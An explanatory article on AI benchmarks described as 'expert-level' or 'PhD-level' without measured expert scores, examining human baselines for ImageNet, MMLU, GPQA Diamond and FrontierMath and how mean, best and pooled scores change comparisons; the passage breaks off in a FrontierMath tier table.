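# AI benchmarks called expert-level without a measured human expert score

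## What "expert-level" can mean on a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Companies that build language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, and many of the tests now consist of questions from university and professional subjects such as organic chemistry, law, medicine and number theory. Test publishers and AI companies often call these tests "expert-level" or "PhD-level". When they first used the label for several of the best-known tests, nobody had given the questions to a group of experts and recorded their scores, although a reader would naturally assume that somebody had. Without those scores, a reader can't compare a model's 45% with expert performance, which might be 90% or 20%.

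### Three meanings of the label

The easiest meaning to satisfy is that people with advanced training in the subject wrote or reviewed the questions. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 tasks from healthcare and other professional fields, has "Expert Level Tasks" in its subtitle. Candidates for writing the tasks had to pass an examination in their own field and then complete a trial assignment, which a senior specialist reviewed. This is good evidence of the writers' expertise, but it doesn't show what they would score on the 1,346 tasks, because the entrance examination is a different test.

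A more demanding meaning is that experts have read the questions and judged that answering them takes advanced training. Such judgements can be wrong even when the judges know the work well. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks set by former consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers, includes a small check on its time estimates. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours per task, against an estimate of 1.70, so the estimate was about a quarter too high. Consultants and lawyers regularly estimate how long work will take, but few people ever have to estimate what share of their colleagues would answer a particular question correctly, so those estimates may be less accurate.

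In the strongest sense, a model is expert-level on a test if it scores as well as experts do. Only someone who has given the test to experts can claim this. Most people probably assume this meaning when a company calls its model "PhD-level".

A question can be written by an expert and judged to need advanced training, yet still be one that most experts get wrong. In an invented example, a biochemist with a doctorate who studies bacterial enzymes asks whether the metal in the active site of acetylene hydratase from the bacterium *Pelobacter acetylenicus* is zinc, nickel, molybdenum or tungsten. The answer is tungsten. Two colleagues review the question and agree that it requires graduate training in biochemistry. Twenty people with doctorates in biochemistry, most of whom work on other topics, then answer it from memory. Eleven pick molybdenum, a sensible guess because many related enzymes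 contain it, and six pick tungsten. The experts' score is therefore 30%, barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

A model that picks tungsten, the right answer, has done better than most biochemists. Molybdenum is the typical biochemist's mistake, so it would be strange to call only the right answer "expert-level". If the same twenty people had a web browser and five minutes, nearly all of them would find the answer, and the experts' score would climb towards 100% with the author's doctorate and the reviewers' verdict unchanged. Many other questions need years of training but are routine for everyone who has had it, so a model that scored 80% on a test full of those would be well behind the profession.

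### What a human baseline consists of

A human baseline is the score that a described group of people got on the benchmark under stated conditions. Without the description, the score is hard to use.

The meaning of "expert-level" depends first on who took the test, and researchers reasonably choose very different groups. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which covers biological tasks that matter for biosecurity, recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience. It required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming, and checked the biologists' résumés. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI systems come to general human ability, instead recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could outscore those adults and still score far below the biologists,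 and a chart could label either group's score "human".

Expertise also depends on the field being tested. An in-field expert is a person tested only on questions from the subject in which they hold or are earning an advanced degree, so a physicist with a PhD who answers questions about cell biology is an intelligent layperson, not an in-field expert.

What "expert-level" means also depends on the experts' time, tools and pay. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. The organisers enforced the ban with screenshots from the freelancing platform and by comparing submissions with AI-written answers. For *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark about judging which experiments are worth running, 24 researchers each spent 4 to 16 paid hours on the relevant literature before starting. They then used the same AI model to write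 their code, under equal budgets of time and computing power, but had no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results.

Older tests often had nothing like this behind their human scores. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, reviewed the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models had overtaken people. The hourly pay they could find ranged from $3.60 to $23.75, and they suspect that the lowest-paid workers did not try very hard. On several tasks, people answered only 100 questions, in one case 3% of the test, while the models answered all of them. Information about who the people were, or even how many there were, was often missing.

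The last ingredient is the arithmetic that turns several people's answers into one number. Suppose three chemists sit a test of ten questions.

| Person | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Chemist B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 50% |
| Chemist C | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 40% |

The mean is 50% and the best attempt is 60%. The pooled score, the share of questions that at least one person or team in the group answered correctly, is 80%, because between them the chemists got questions 1 to 8 right. A model with 55% is therefore above "the human score" if that is the mean, but below it if that is the best attempt. A model with 70% scores higher than every individual chemist but lower than the pooled score. A majority vote, which most of the SuperGLUE tasks used, gives 40%, because questions 1 to 4 are the only ones that at least two chemists got right.

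Each of these scores is appropriate for some questions. The mean is what to expect from a typical member of the group, and the best attempt is what a strong member managed that day. The pooled score is harder to interpret because it assumes the group always knows which member to believe, which it usually doesn't. It also depends on the size of the group, since adding a member can raise it but never lower it. *TasteVal* takes the best human attempt separately for each task, with at least two experts per task. The resulting score may be higher than any single researcher achieved, so it behaves more like a pooled score than like one person's best.

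### The human score on ImageNet

A famous human baseline in computer vision is weak on nearly all of these points. In the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported a human error rate of 5.1% in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

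Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, produced that figure alone, using labelling software he had written. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 of the 100,000 in the test. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues call both "expert annotators", meaning that they had learned much of the list of categories. Neither was an expert on what the photographs showed, and 37% of Karpathy's errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 kinds of dog.

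The next year, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues reported a program with 4.94% error and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the subtitle, though they added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The program's error was lower than Karpathy's by 0.16 of a percentage point, or two to three photographs in 1,500. Because his score came from a random sample of 1,500 images, it has a standard error of about 0.6 of a point, so the comparison could not show that the program was more accurate than Karpathy, let alone than people in general. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht describe the field's approach to measuring human accuracy as "rather casual".

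The year in which programs first beat humans on ImageNet depends on which person is the baseline. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people had a median of 81% correct, which the winning program of 2012 already exceeded. The 2013 winner would have beaten the second annotator's 12.0% error rate. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people much more thoroughly and accepted any correct label for a photograph that shows several things. By that scoring, only the best models of 2020 matched the best of the five people, who still scored higher on the 590 categories of inanimate objects, with over 99% against 95%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reported that newer models outperformed the same person overall, but not on objects.

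Whether a program beats humans also depends on how the human score is calculated. Karpathy and the second annotator both labelled 204 of the images. Their mean score was 91.4% correct, Karpathy's, the better of the two, was 94.6%, and their pooled score was 97.5%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, scored 95.1%, which was above the mean, one image better than Karpathy, and below the pooled score. On the full 1,500 images that Karpathy labelled, he had a lower error rate than GoogLeNet, 5.1% against 6.8%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still repeats the original number, giving an error of about 5% for "a trained human".

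### Why so many tests have no baseline

Money is the obvious reason a benchmark might lack a measured expert score. Outside experts attempted 96 of the tasks in *APEX-Agents*, a fifth of the benchmark. At 1.37 hours each, attempting every task once would have taken around 660 hours from professionals with a median of eleven years' experience, and one attempt per task is a thin baseline. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking the facts in AI-written research reports, took more than 400 hours of specialists' time at about $30 an hour, or upwards of $12,000. That money paid for building the answers, not for anyone to take the test. A baseline needs additional people, because question writers can't sensibly be tested on their own questions.

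Money isn't always enough to recruit suitable people. Even for photographs of dogs and household objects, Shankar and colleagues found it hard to get outsiders to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of images. They wanted more than five labellers, but ended up with five, who had all co-written the paper. As questions get narrower, fewer people are suitable, and seniority is a poor guide to who they are. *DeepFact* hired current PhD students, each to check reports on their own research questions, because professors in pilot rounds had often been less alert to fine details.

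An expert score is harder to measure on a broad test. On a test such as Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of academic subjects, any one person is an expert in the field of only a small fraction of the questions. An expert score would have to come from many small groups, one for each subject. With fifty subjects, even a small sample of three people per subject would require 150 recruits.

Some makers also have a reason to limit who sees the questions, and testing human experts means showing the questions to more people. If questions circulate, they can end up in the text companies use to train their models, and a model may then have already seen the answers. Most of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, is private for this reason.

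These obstacles are a better reason for not having a human baseline than for failing to mention that it is missing. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for the quality of benchmarks, gives 15 points for a human score with an account of how it was obtained, 10 for a score without the account, 5 for a passing mention and none for no mention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI companies should report when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under its recommendations, a company that has a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, how they performed and how their test differed from the model's. A company without one should explain why and offer some other point of comparison, which takes about a paragraph.

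## The estimated expert score on MMLU and the measured one on GPQA

MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and AI companies have often printed a model's score on them next to a score for human experts. The expert score for MMLU is an estimate based on examination statistics and guesswork. The one for GPQA was measured by scoring scientists' answers to questions from their own fields.

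### How MMLU's authors arrived at 89.8%

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them from free online sources. Some were practice questions for examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for graduate admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise. Others came from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

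MMLU's 57 subjects differ a lot in how much training they need. Professional Law and Professional Medicine take years of study, but fourteen subjects have "High School" in their names, another is Elementary Mathematics, and Miscellaneous includes questions about popular culture. It isn't obvious who would count as an expert in Miscellaneous.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated "expert-level accuracy" on MMLU as a whole at approximately 89.8%. Where a subject's questions came from a real examination, they used the 95th-percentile score. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess". In explaining this method, they give a number for only one examination, the medical licensing examination, at around 87%, and don't say how many subjects rest on guesses. Some must, because an examination board is unlikely to publish percentiles for subjects such as Miscellaneous or Moral Scenarios,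 in which a model has to predict ordinary people's moral judgements of everyday situations.

Even the parts of the estimate that come from real examinations don't reflect a typical expert's score. The people who sit the medical licensing examination are mostly medical students and recent graduates, and the 95th percentile is a score that only the best of them reach. A practising cardiologist might do better on cardiology questions and worse on the rest. The High School Psychology questions resemble those of the Advanced Placement examination, which American pupils take at school, so if the estimate uses that examination's 95th percentile, the expert score for the subject is one that a very good seventeen-year-old would get.

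The 89.8% estimate also combines scores from different people. Nobody is at the 95th percentile in law, virology, econometrics and formal logic at once, so the estimate is closer to the score of a team that has a strong candidate for each subject and gives each question to the right member. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar when they remark that humans master several subjects but lack a model's breadth. The team's score is a demanding but fine target for a single model taking all 57 tests, but a model that falls short of it may still beat any individual expert on the test as a whole.

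Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MMLU, report only one measured human score on it. They recruited workers without specialist training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the same paper, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, beat the workers with a score of 43.9%.

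Hendrycks and colleagues called the models of the time "subhuman" in all 57 subjects because none matched "expert-level performance (90%)" in any of them. The 90% was their estimate of average expert accuracy across subjects, rounded up, and they applied it to each subject separately. In medicine, where they had an examination result, the threshold should have been 87%. The difference didn't affect their conclusion in 2020, because the best result in any subject was 82.5%, in marketing.

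### How the estimate became a human score

In *Scaling Language Models* (December 2021), DeepMind researchers reported that their model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 89.8% for what they fairly described as "estimated human expert performance". They also wrote that Gopher had almost halved the gap between GPT-3 and human experts. Measured against 89.8%, the gap shrank from 45.9 points to 29.8, or by about a third. If experts would actually have scored 75%, it shrank by slightly more than half. The share of the gap that Gopher closed therefore depended on an expert score that was partly a guess.

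Three months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, omitted the word "estimated". Its table of MMLU scores lists "Average human expert performance" at 89.8%. This number is an average only in the sense that it covers 57 subjects, though most readers would take it to be the mean score of a group of experts. The table presents it in the same way as the 34.5% for the "Average human rater", which real people did score.

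Google announced Gemini, a new family of models, in December 2023. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes human expert performance as "gauged at 89.8% by the benchmark authors", and presents Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family, as the first to exceed it, with 90.04%. "Gauged" can mean either measured or estimated. In the public announcement, *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU" and didn't mention that the experts' score was an estimate. Google's product page for Gemini displayed 90.0% for Ultra beside 89.8% for "Human expert (MMLU)". The technology magazine New Atlas then reported that Ultra had outperformed human experts, citing the 89.8% and stressing that this meant "experts, not the average human".

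None of these writers invented anything, and their citations lead back to a 2020 paper that contains the words "educated guess". But Google could truthfully have claimed only that Ultra scored slightly higher than the test's authors thought top examination candidates would.

The lead, 0.24 of a percentage point, was also far too small for an estimate of this kind, since educated guesses are rarely accurate to half a point. If the 57 subjects count equally, raising the guess by 14 points for one subject, or by half a point for half of them, would have put the experts back ahead.

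Ultra's score of 90.04% also depended on how it answered. The model wrote 32 worked solutions to each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it gave the answer it rated most likely without any working. In the more usual format, where a model sees five solved examples and then answers once, Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and well below the estimate for experts. With the 32-solution method, GPT-4 improved only to 87.29%.

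Google was entitled to use the method that suited its model best, and exam candidates can also work through a question on paper before choosing an option. But no group of experts took MMLU, so nobody can say whether the estimated expert score of 89.8% assumes a similar chance to work through the questions.

### Errors in MMLU's answer key

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. This includes questions that are merely unclear, so the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong or not uniquely right (the key error rate) must be lower.

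Many of the faults look like copying errors. A question in Econometrics refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In College Chemistry, the end of a long question sometimes became option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. One Formal Logic question offers the same formula twice, with and without a redundant pair of brackets, and the answer key lists only one as correct.

Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions the experts checked. For 33% of the checked questions, the key has the wrong option. A virologist who answered all of these questions correctly would therefore score at most 67%, below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues called expert-level in every subject. Gema and colleagues retested ten leading models, which scored between 55% and 60% on all the checked Virology questions and between 86% and 93% on those without a fault.

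The faults in MMLU's questions make the estimate less accurate even where it comes from real examinations. The 87% in medicine is what strong candidates scored on a paper checked by an examination board. The same candidates would lose marks on miscopied versions of the questions, so 89.8% is probably too high even for people at the 95th percentile, at least on MMLU as it stands. At a fault rate of 6.49%, about 910 of the 14,079 questions that MMLU uses for scoring models are faulty, while Ultra's lead over the estimate is about 34 questions.

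A model that has seen the test before can also gain from errors in the answer key, an advantage that a lawyer new to the test would not have. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models agreed with the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Knowledge of law or logic would not easily produce that result, and Gema and colleagues take it as possible evidence that the models had memorised MMLU questions during training.

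### What experts and non-experts scored on GPQA

David Rein and colleagues, several of them at New York University, published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, again with four options each. "Google-proof" means a person without the right training shouldn't be able to find the answer by searching the web.

An expert in the field wrote each question on the test. Two other experts, who held or were working towards a PhD in that field, then answered it independently. Skilled people from outside the field also tried the question, with unrestricted access to the web, and spent over 30 minutes on it on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results as 65% correct for the experts and 34% for the non-experts.

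The 65% expert score on GPQA is a mean over many people, each of whom answered only some of the questions. With two answers to each of at least 448 questions, chance variation in the questions should move the mean by only about two percentage points. The score is much lower than people might expect of experts, and a guess based on the 90% estimated for MMLU would have been 25 points too high.

A second figure, 74%, often appears alongside the 65%. *Sanity Checks* explains it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions they had found to be flawed. This looks like a misreading. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, says the discount is for the experts' own clear mistakes. That fits a post on an NYU website in which the GPQA team uses 74% as the low end of a range for the share of questions with an objectively correct answer. They reason that an expert who gets a question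 wrong and later admits a slip has, in effect, confirmed the answer key.

The 74% is therefore mainly useful for judging the questions. It is too generous as a human score, because people don't normally get marks for mistakes they recognise later. Models don't either, although they also make slips that they can correct when somebody points them out. The 65% is the better number for comparing a model with the experts.

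The post also clarifies that the 65% is expert accuracy on GPQA's extended set, which contains every question the writers submitted, before any filtering. Summaries usually attach the score to the 448-question version, on which the experts probably did somewhat better. The extended set gives a better baseline because nobody had selected its questions based on how the experts did on them.

By itself, an expert score of 65% could mean that the questions need a scientist's training, that they are trivia anyone could look up (like the invented question about acetylene hydratase), or that a third of the answers in the key are wrong.

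Skilled non-experts had web access and half an hour per question but scored only nine points above chance, so the answers were not easy to look up. The experts scored 31 points higher than the non-experts. If the answer keys had been mostly wrong or arbitrary, the two groups would have scored about the same. The gap is good evidence that training in the field is what helps people answer the questions.

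A standard correction for guessing makes the gap look even larger. Suppose that people either know the answer or pick blindly among the four options. If they know a share *k* of the answers, their expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (4*s* − 1)/3.

A score of 65% then corresponds to knowing 53% of the answers, and 34% to knowing 12%. These figures are rough, because people can often rule out an option or two and guess among the rest. By this estimate, the experts knew more than four times as many answers as the non-experts.

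MMLU's crowd workers scored 34.5%, almost the same as GPQA's non-experts. The crowd workers had no specialist training and answered questions that included elementary arithmetic, while GPQA's non-experts were highly skilled and searched the web for half an hour per question.

### Why the expert score on Diamond is hard to read

Most published GPQA scores for AI models come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question was included only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and at least one of the two expert validators got it right. If the other expert got it wrong, it had to be because of a clear, demonstrable mistake. This selection relied on human answers, whereas Humanity's Last Exam used model filtering, which drops questions that existing AI models answer correctly.

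This is a sensible way to find good questions, because the writer's answer is probably right when specialists independently arrive at it. GPQA notes that their agreement doesn't guarantee this, since a validator can pick the right option for the wrong reason, and estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer. LabIndex cites a later estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that at least 90% are valid.

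But this selection inflates the validators' own score on Diamond, because the test's makers chose questions that those validators had answered correctly. To see how large the effect can be, suppose two experts each answer the same 200 questions, half easier and half harder, and the makers keep only those that both get right.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
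| Chance that an expert is right | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Questions that both experts get right | 64 | 25 | 89 |
| Right answers expected from a new expert on the questions kept | 51.2 | 12.5 | 63.7 (72%) |

The two experts score 100% on the 89 remaining questions because the makers kept only the questions both answered correctly. A new expert with the same knowledge would score about 72%, which is above the original 65% because easier questions were more likely to be kept. The other 28 points come from luck, which helped the first two experts on these particular questions and won't reliably help anyone else.

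Diamond's actual rule is looser and allows one of the two expert validators to have made a mistake. At least one validator was still right on every question, so their mean score can't fall below 50%, however little they know. LabIndex gives the mean as 81.3%. If every question had exactly two validators, both were right on about 63% of the questions and only one was right on the other 37%. The 81.3% alone doesn't show how much of the score comes from the validators' knowledge and how much from how the questions were selected.

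The non-experts' score on Diamond is instead too low, because a question qualified only if most of them answered it wrong. The gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond therefore exaggerates the value of training, and the gap on the unfiltered questions measures it better.

### OpenAI's test of PhD holders

The remedy is to give the selected questions to new experts, as OpenAI did. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced OpenAI's model o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to surpass them. The model scored 77.3% when it answered each question once. The text of the post doesn't give the experts' score, but Human Progress quotes a press report in which OpenAI put it at just under 70%.

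OpenAI's recruits scored about eleven points below the 81.3% of GPQA's own validators. A drop would be expected because the questions had been selected using the validators' answers, not the recruits'. The recruits may also have known less, had less time or tried less hard. The post doesn't report how many there were, what they were paid, how long they had or whether they could use the web.

The post also doesn't make clear whether the chemists saw only chemistry questions. Most of the recruits probably stayed within their own fields, because GPQA's skilled non-experts scored 34% even with the web, and a group that answered mostly outside its own subjects is unlikely to have reached 70%.

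Whether o1 outperformed experts on Diamond depends on the baseline, because its 77.3% is above the score of OpenAI's recruits but below that of GPQA's validators. The recruits are the fairer comparison because the selection of Diamond questions inflates the validators' score. However, the recruits' baseline is less completely described and comes from the company that made o1. If one recruit answered each of the 198 questions, the recruits' score would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so o1 was probably ahead, but its lead is too small to rely on.

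The model's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI published no matching scores for the experts, so o1 may have beaten the physicists easily and lost to the chemists. A single number for "PhDs" hides any such difference, as does the post's opening claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy". Later in the post, OpenAI warns that the result doesn't make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at solving some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve.

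Other people have scored far lower on the same questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested ways of combining human and AI answers, participants chose the right option in 38.2% of 513 answers to Diamond questions. Even this figure may overstate their ability, because the right option always came first on the screen, which would have helped anyone who tended to pick the first option.

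Human scores on Diamond thus range from 38% to 81%, depending on who answered and how they were given the questions. The human score that readers most often see beside the model scores may be a different one, 65%. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a widely used page of model rankings, describes Diamond as the 198 hardest GPQA questions, on which PhD experts achieve 65%. Experts got that score on the unfiltered set, and no group is known to have scored 65% on Diamond.

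The best models now score well above all of these human baselines. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top result of 95.45% as of September 2026, about 14 points above GPQA's validators and more than 25 above OpenAI's recruits. The choice of baseline used to determine whether models or humans were ahead on Diamond, but now it affects only the size of the models' lead.

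## FrontierMath, from authors' difficulty ratings to a human competition

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch called the problems "expert-level" from the start, based on the judgement of the mathematicians who wrote and reviewed them. Less than five months later, it paid about forty people to attempt 23 of the problems. FrontierMath therefore has a measured human score, unlike MMLU, where the expert score was an estimate. But the score is hard to interpret because the 23 problems weren't typical of the benchmark and only about half the participants were experts.

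### How mathematicians wrote and rated the problems

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first version, according to the launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). They included professors, people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and a computer had to be able to check the answer, which could be a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. Problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hadn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

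Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty rating. The label "expert-level" and the claim that a typical problem takes expert mathematicians "hours or days" both rested on this review. Besiroglu and colleagues cite no timed attempts. In *APEX-Agents*, specialists overestimated the time needed for familiar office work by about a quarter. Someone estimating how long a stranger would need for a new mathematics problem has less information to work from.

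Epoch also showed some of the research-level problems to Fields medallists. Terence Tao thought that, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term was something like a graduate student from a related field working with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said that the ones he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. These comments are good evidence that the problems are hard, but they also suggest that Gowers, though an expert mathematician, might have scored close to zero on those problems if he had taken the test that day.

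None of the six AI models that Epoch tried at launch solved more than 2% of the problems. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that this showed a large gap between AI and "the collective prowess of the mathematics community", but they had no score for that community. If it means everyone who wrote a problem, its pooled score is 100% almost by definition, because each author had already solved their own. Any one author working alone would probably have scored far below that, as the models did.

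OpenAI paid for the work. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the statements and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch admitted that many of the mathematicians hadn't known these details. The arrangement also matters for the human comparison, because the model Epoch later compared with people was one of OpenAI's.

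### What the tiers mean

Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Its account of the human competition describes Tiers 1, 2 and 3 as roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* rates Tier 3 lower, describing its hardest problems as exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4, which was added later. Graduate students have not taken the test, which makes it harder to tell which description is more accurate.

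Epoch also changed the mix of tiers, from an announced split of 25%, 50% and 25% across Tiers 1 to 3 to 20%, 40% and 40% by February 2025. A solver who finds Tier 3 much harder than Tier 1 would score lower on the later version with the same ability. By Epoch's own rating, Tier 1, a fifth of this "expert-level" benchmark, is at about the level of an undergraduate course for very good students.

Tier 4 consists of 50 harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025. Several dozen mathematicians finished writing the set at a two-day meeting. Epoch AI had asked each of them to bring a problem built on a technique from their own research, and they then worked with colleagues from neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for AI to solve. A panel of judges gave an award for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to go unsolved by AI.

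Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań who wrote one of the problems, described the process to Research in Poland (2025). Participants tried their problems on advanced AI models, revised those that the models solved too easily and threw many out. This is close to model filtering, and it makes a problem hard for the AI models of 2025 but not necessarily for mathematicians. Naskręcki's solution to his own problem fills 13 pages. He thought that a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month just to find an approach to a Tier 4 problem, and that nobody could solve all 50.

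Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a shorter estimate, that the problems can take experts weeks. People who know the problems well made both estimates, which could easily be right but could also be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, because an author who has spent years on a technique can't easily tell how quickly someone else would come up with it.

### The competition at MIT

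Epoch AI held its competition on 30 March 2025 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for instance through a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. Epoch divided about forty participants into eight teams of four or five and gave them four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write programs, but not consult generative AI or anyone outside their team. The top three places earned $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else got $150.

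Epoch would have preferred all-expert teams with a specialist in every field. It counted people as experts in a field if they named it as their preferred area and either had a graduate degree in it or were working on a PhD in it. Most participants came from the mathematical community around Boston, and most teams were about half undergraduates and half experts. With four or five members, such a team had only two or three experts, and none of the eight teams had a specialist in each of the four fields that the harder problems came from (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory).

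The choice of problems favoured the participants. FrontierMath covers so much of mathematics that nobody knows all the background, whereas a language model has been trained on text about nearly every topic. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so it picked seven "general" problems that a clever undergraduate could approach and 16 "advanced" ones suited to the experts taking part. (It dropped an eighth general problem after finding that its author was competing.) This was a reasonable decision, but the result only describes how people did on problems chosen to suit them.

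The model was o4-mini-medium, OpenAI's o4-mini set to medium reasoning effort. At the time, it was the best system on FrontierMath.

| | Problems solved out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the teams' range | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Upper end of the teams' range | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams, pooled | 8 | 35% |

The model answered 0.6 more problems correctly than the average team. With one fewer correct answer, it would have scored 17%, below the team average. Epoch called the two roughly on par, which seems right.

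A confidence interval shows how little five correct answers out of 23 can establish. If the 23 problems are a sample from a larger supply of similar ones, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for the share that the model would solve is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* = 5/23, *n* = 23 and *z* = 1.96. It runs from 9.7% to 41.9%. Both the average team's 19% and the pooled 35% lie inside it. The teams and the model had the same problems, so an unlucky selection would have hurt both and some of this uncertainty cancels in a comparison, but not enough to rescue a lead of half a problem.

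By June, Epoch staff were already simplifying the result. In the introduction to a different study, they wrote that o4-mini had outperformed "the average team of mathematicians", though about half of the team members were undergraduates.

The contest rules may also have lowered the teams' scores in the table, which count every problem equally. The contest awarded two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each of the five categories in which a team solved at least one problem. This gave teams that wanted the prize money a reason to spend time on hard problems in several fields, even if they could have solved more problems by sticking to the general ones. The model didn't face this trade-off because it attempted each problem separately.

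Teams also had only four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is about 12 minutes per problem, or just under an hour of one person's time if five people divide the work. At launch, Epoch had said that a typical problem takes an expert hours or days. A team worked for around 20 person-hours and got an average of 4.4 correct answers, which is between four and five person-hours per correct answer, including time spent on failed attempts. In a survey after the contest, participants reported spending a mean of 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch expects that people would have done substantially better with more time, and cites work on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off.

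Epoch's best guess for human performance on the 23 problems was 20% to 30%, between the mean and the pooled score. The mean is a little unfair to people because every team lacked a specialist in some field. The pooled score is too generous to them because they get up to eight attempts at problems within several teams' expertise, while the model gets one.

Epoch also checked the eight problems rated as needing an undergraduate background or less, where a team's lack of specialists should matter least. The model solved about half of them, much like the average team, and the pooled score was 75%. Gaps in the teams' knowledge therefore don't seem to fully explain the rough tie.

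### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

Most readers want to know how people would do on all of FrontierMath, and the competition had a different mix of difficulty. Tier 3 supplied 70% of its problems, against 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch therefore worked out a separate score for each tier and weighted the three scores by the tiers' shares of the full benchmark:

reweighted score = 0.2 × (Tier 1 solved / 4) + 0.4 × (Tier 2 solved / 3) + 0.4 × (Tier 3 solved / 16).

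This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI doesn't report how many problems were solved in each tier, but the pooled teams and the model each have only one combination of tier counts that fits the published percentages.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | What one problem adds to the reweighted score | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini-medium |
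|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.0 points | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.3 points | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.5 points | 2 | 2 |
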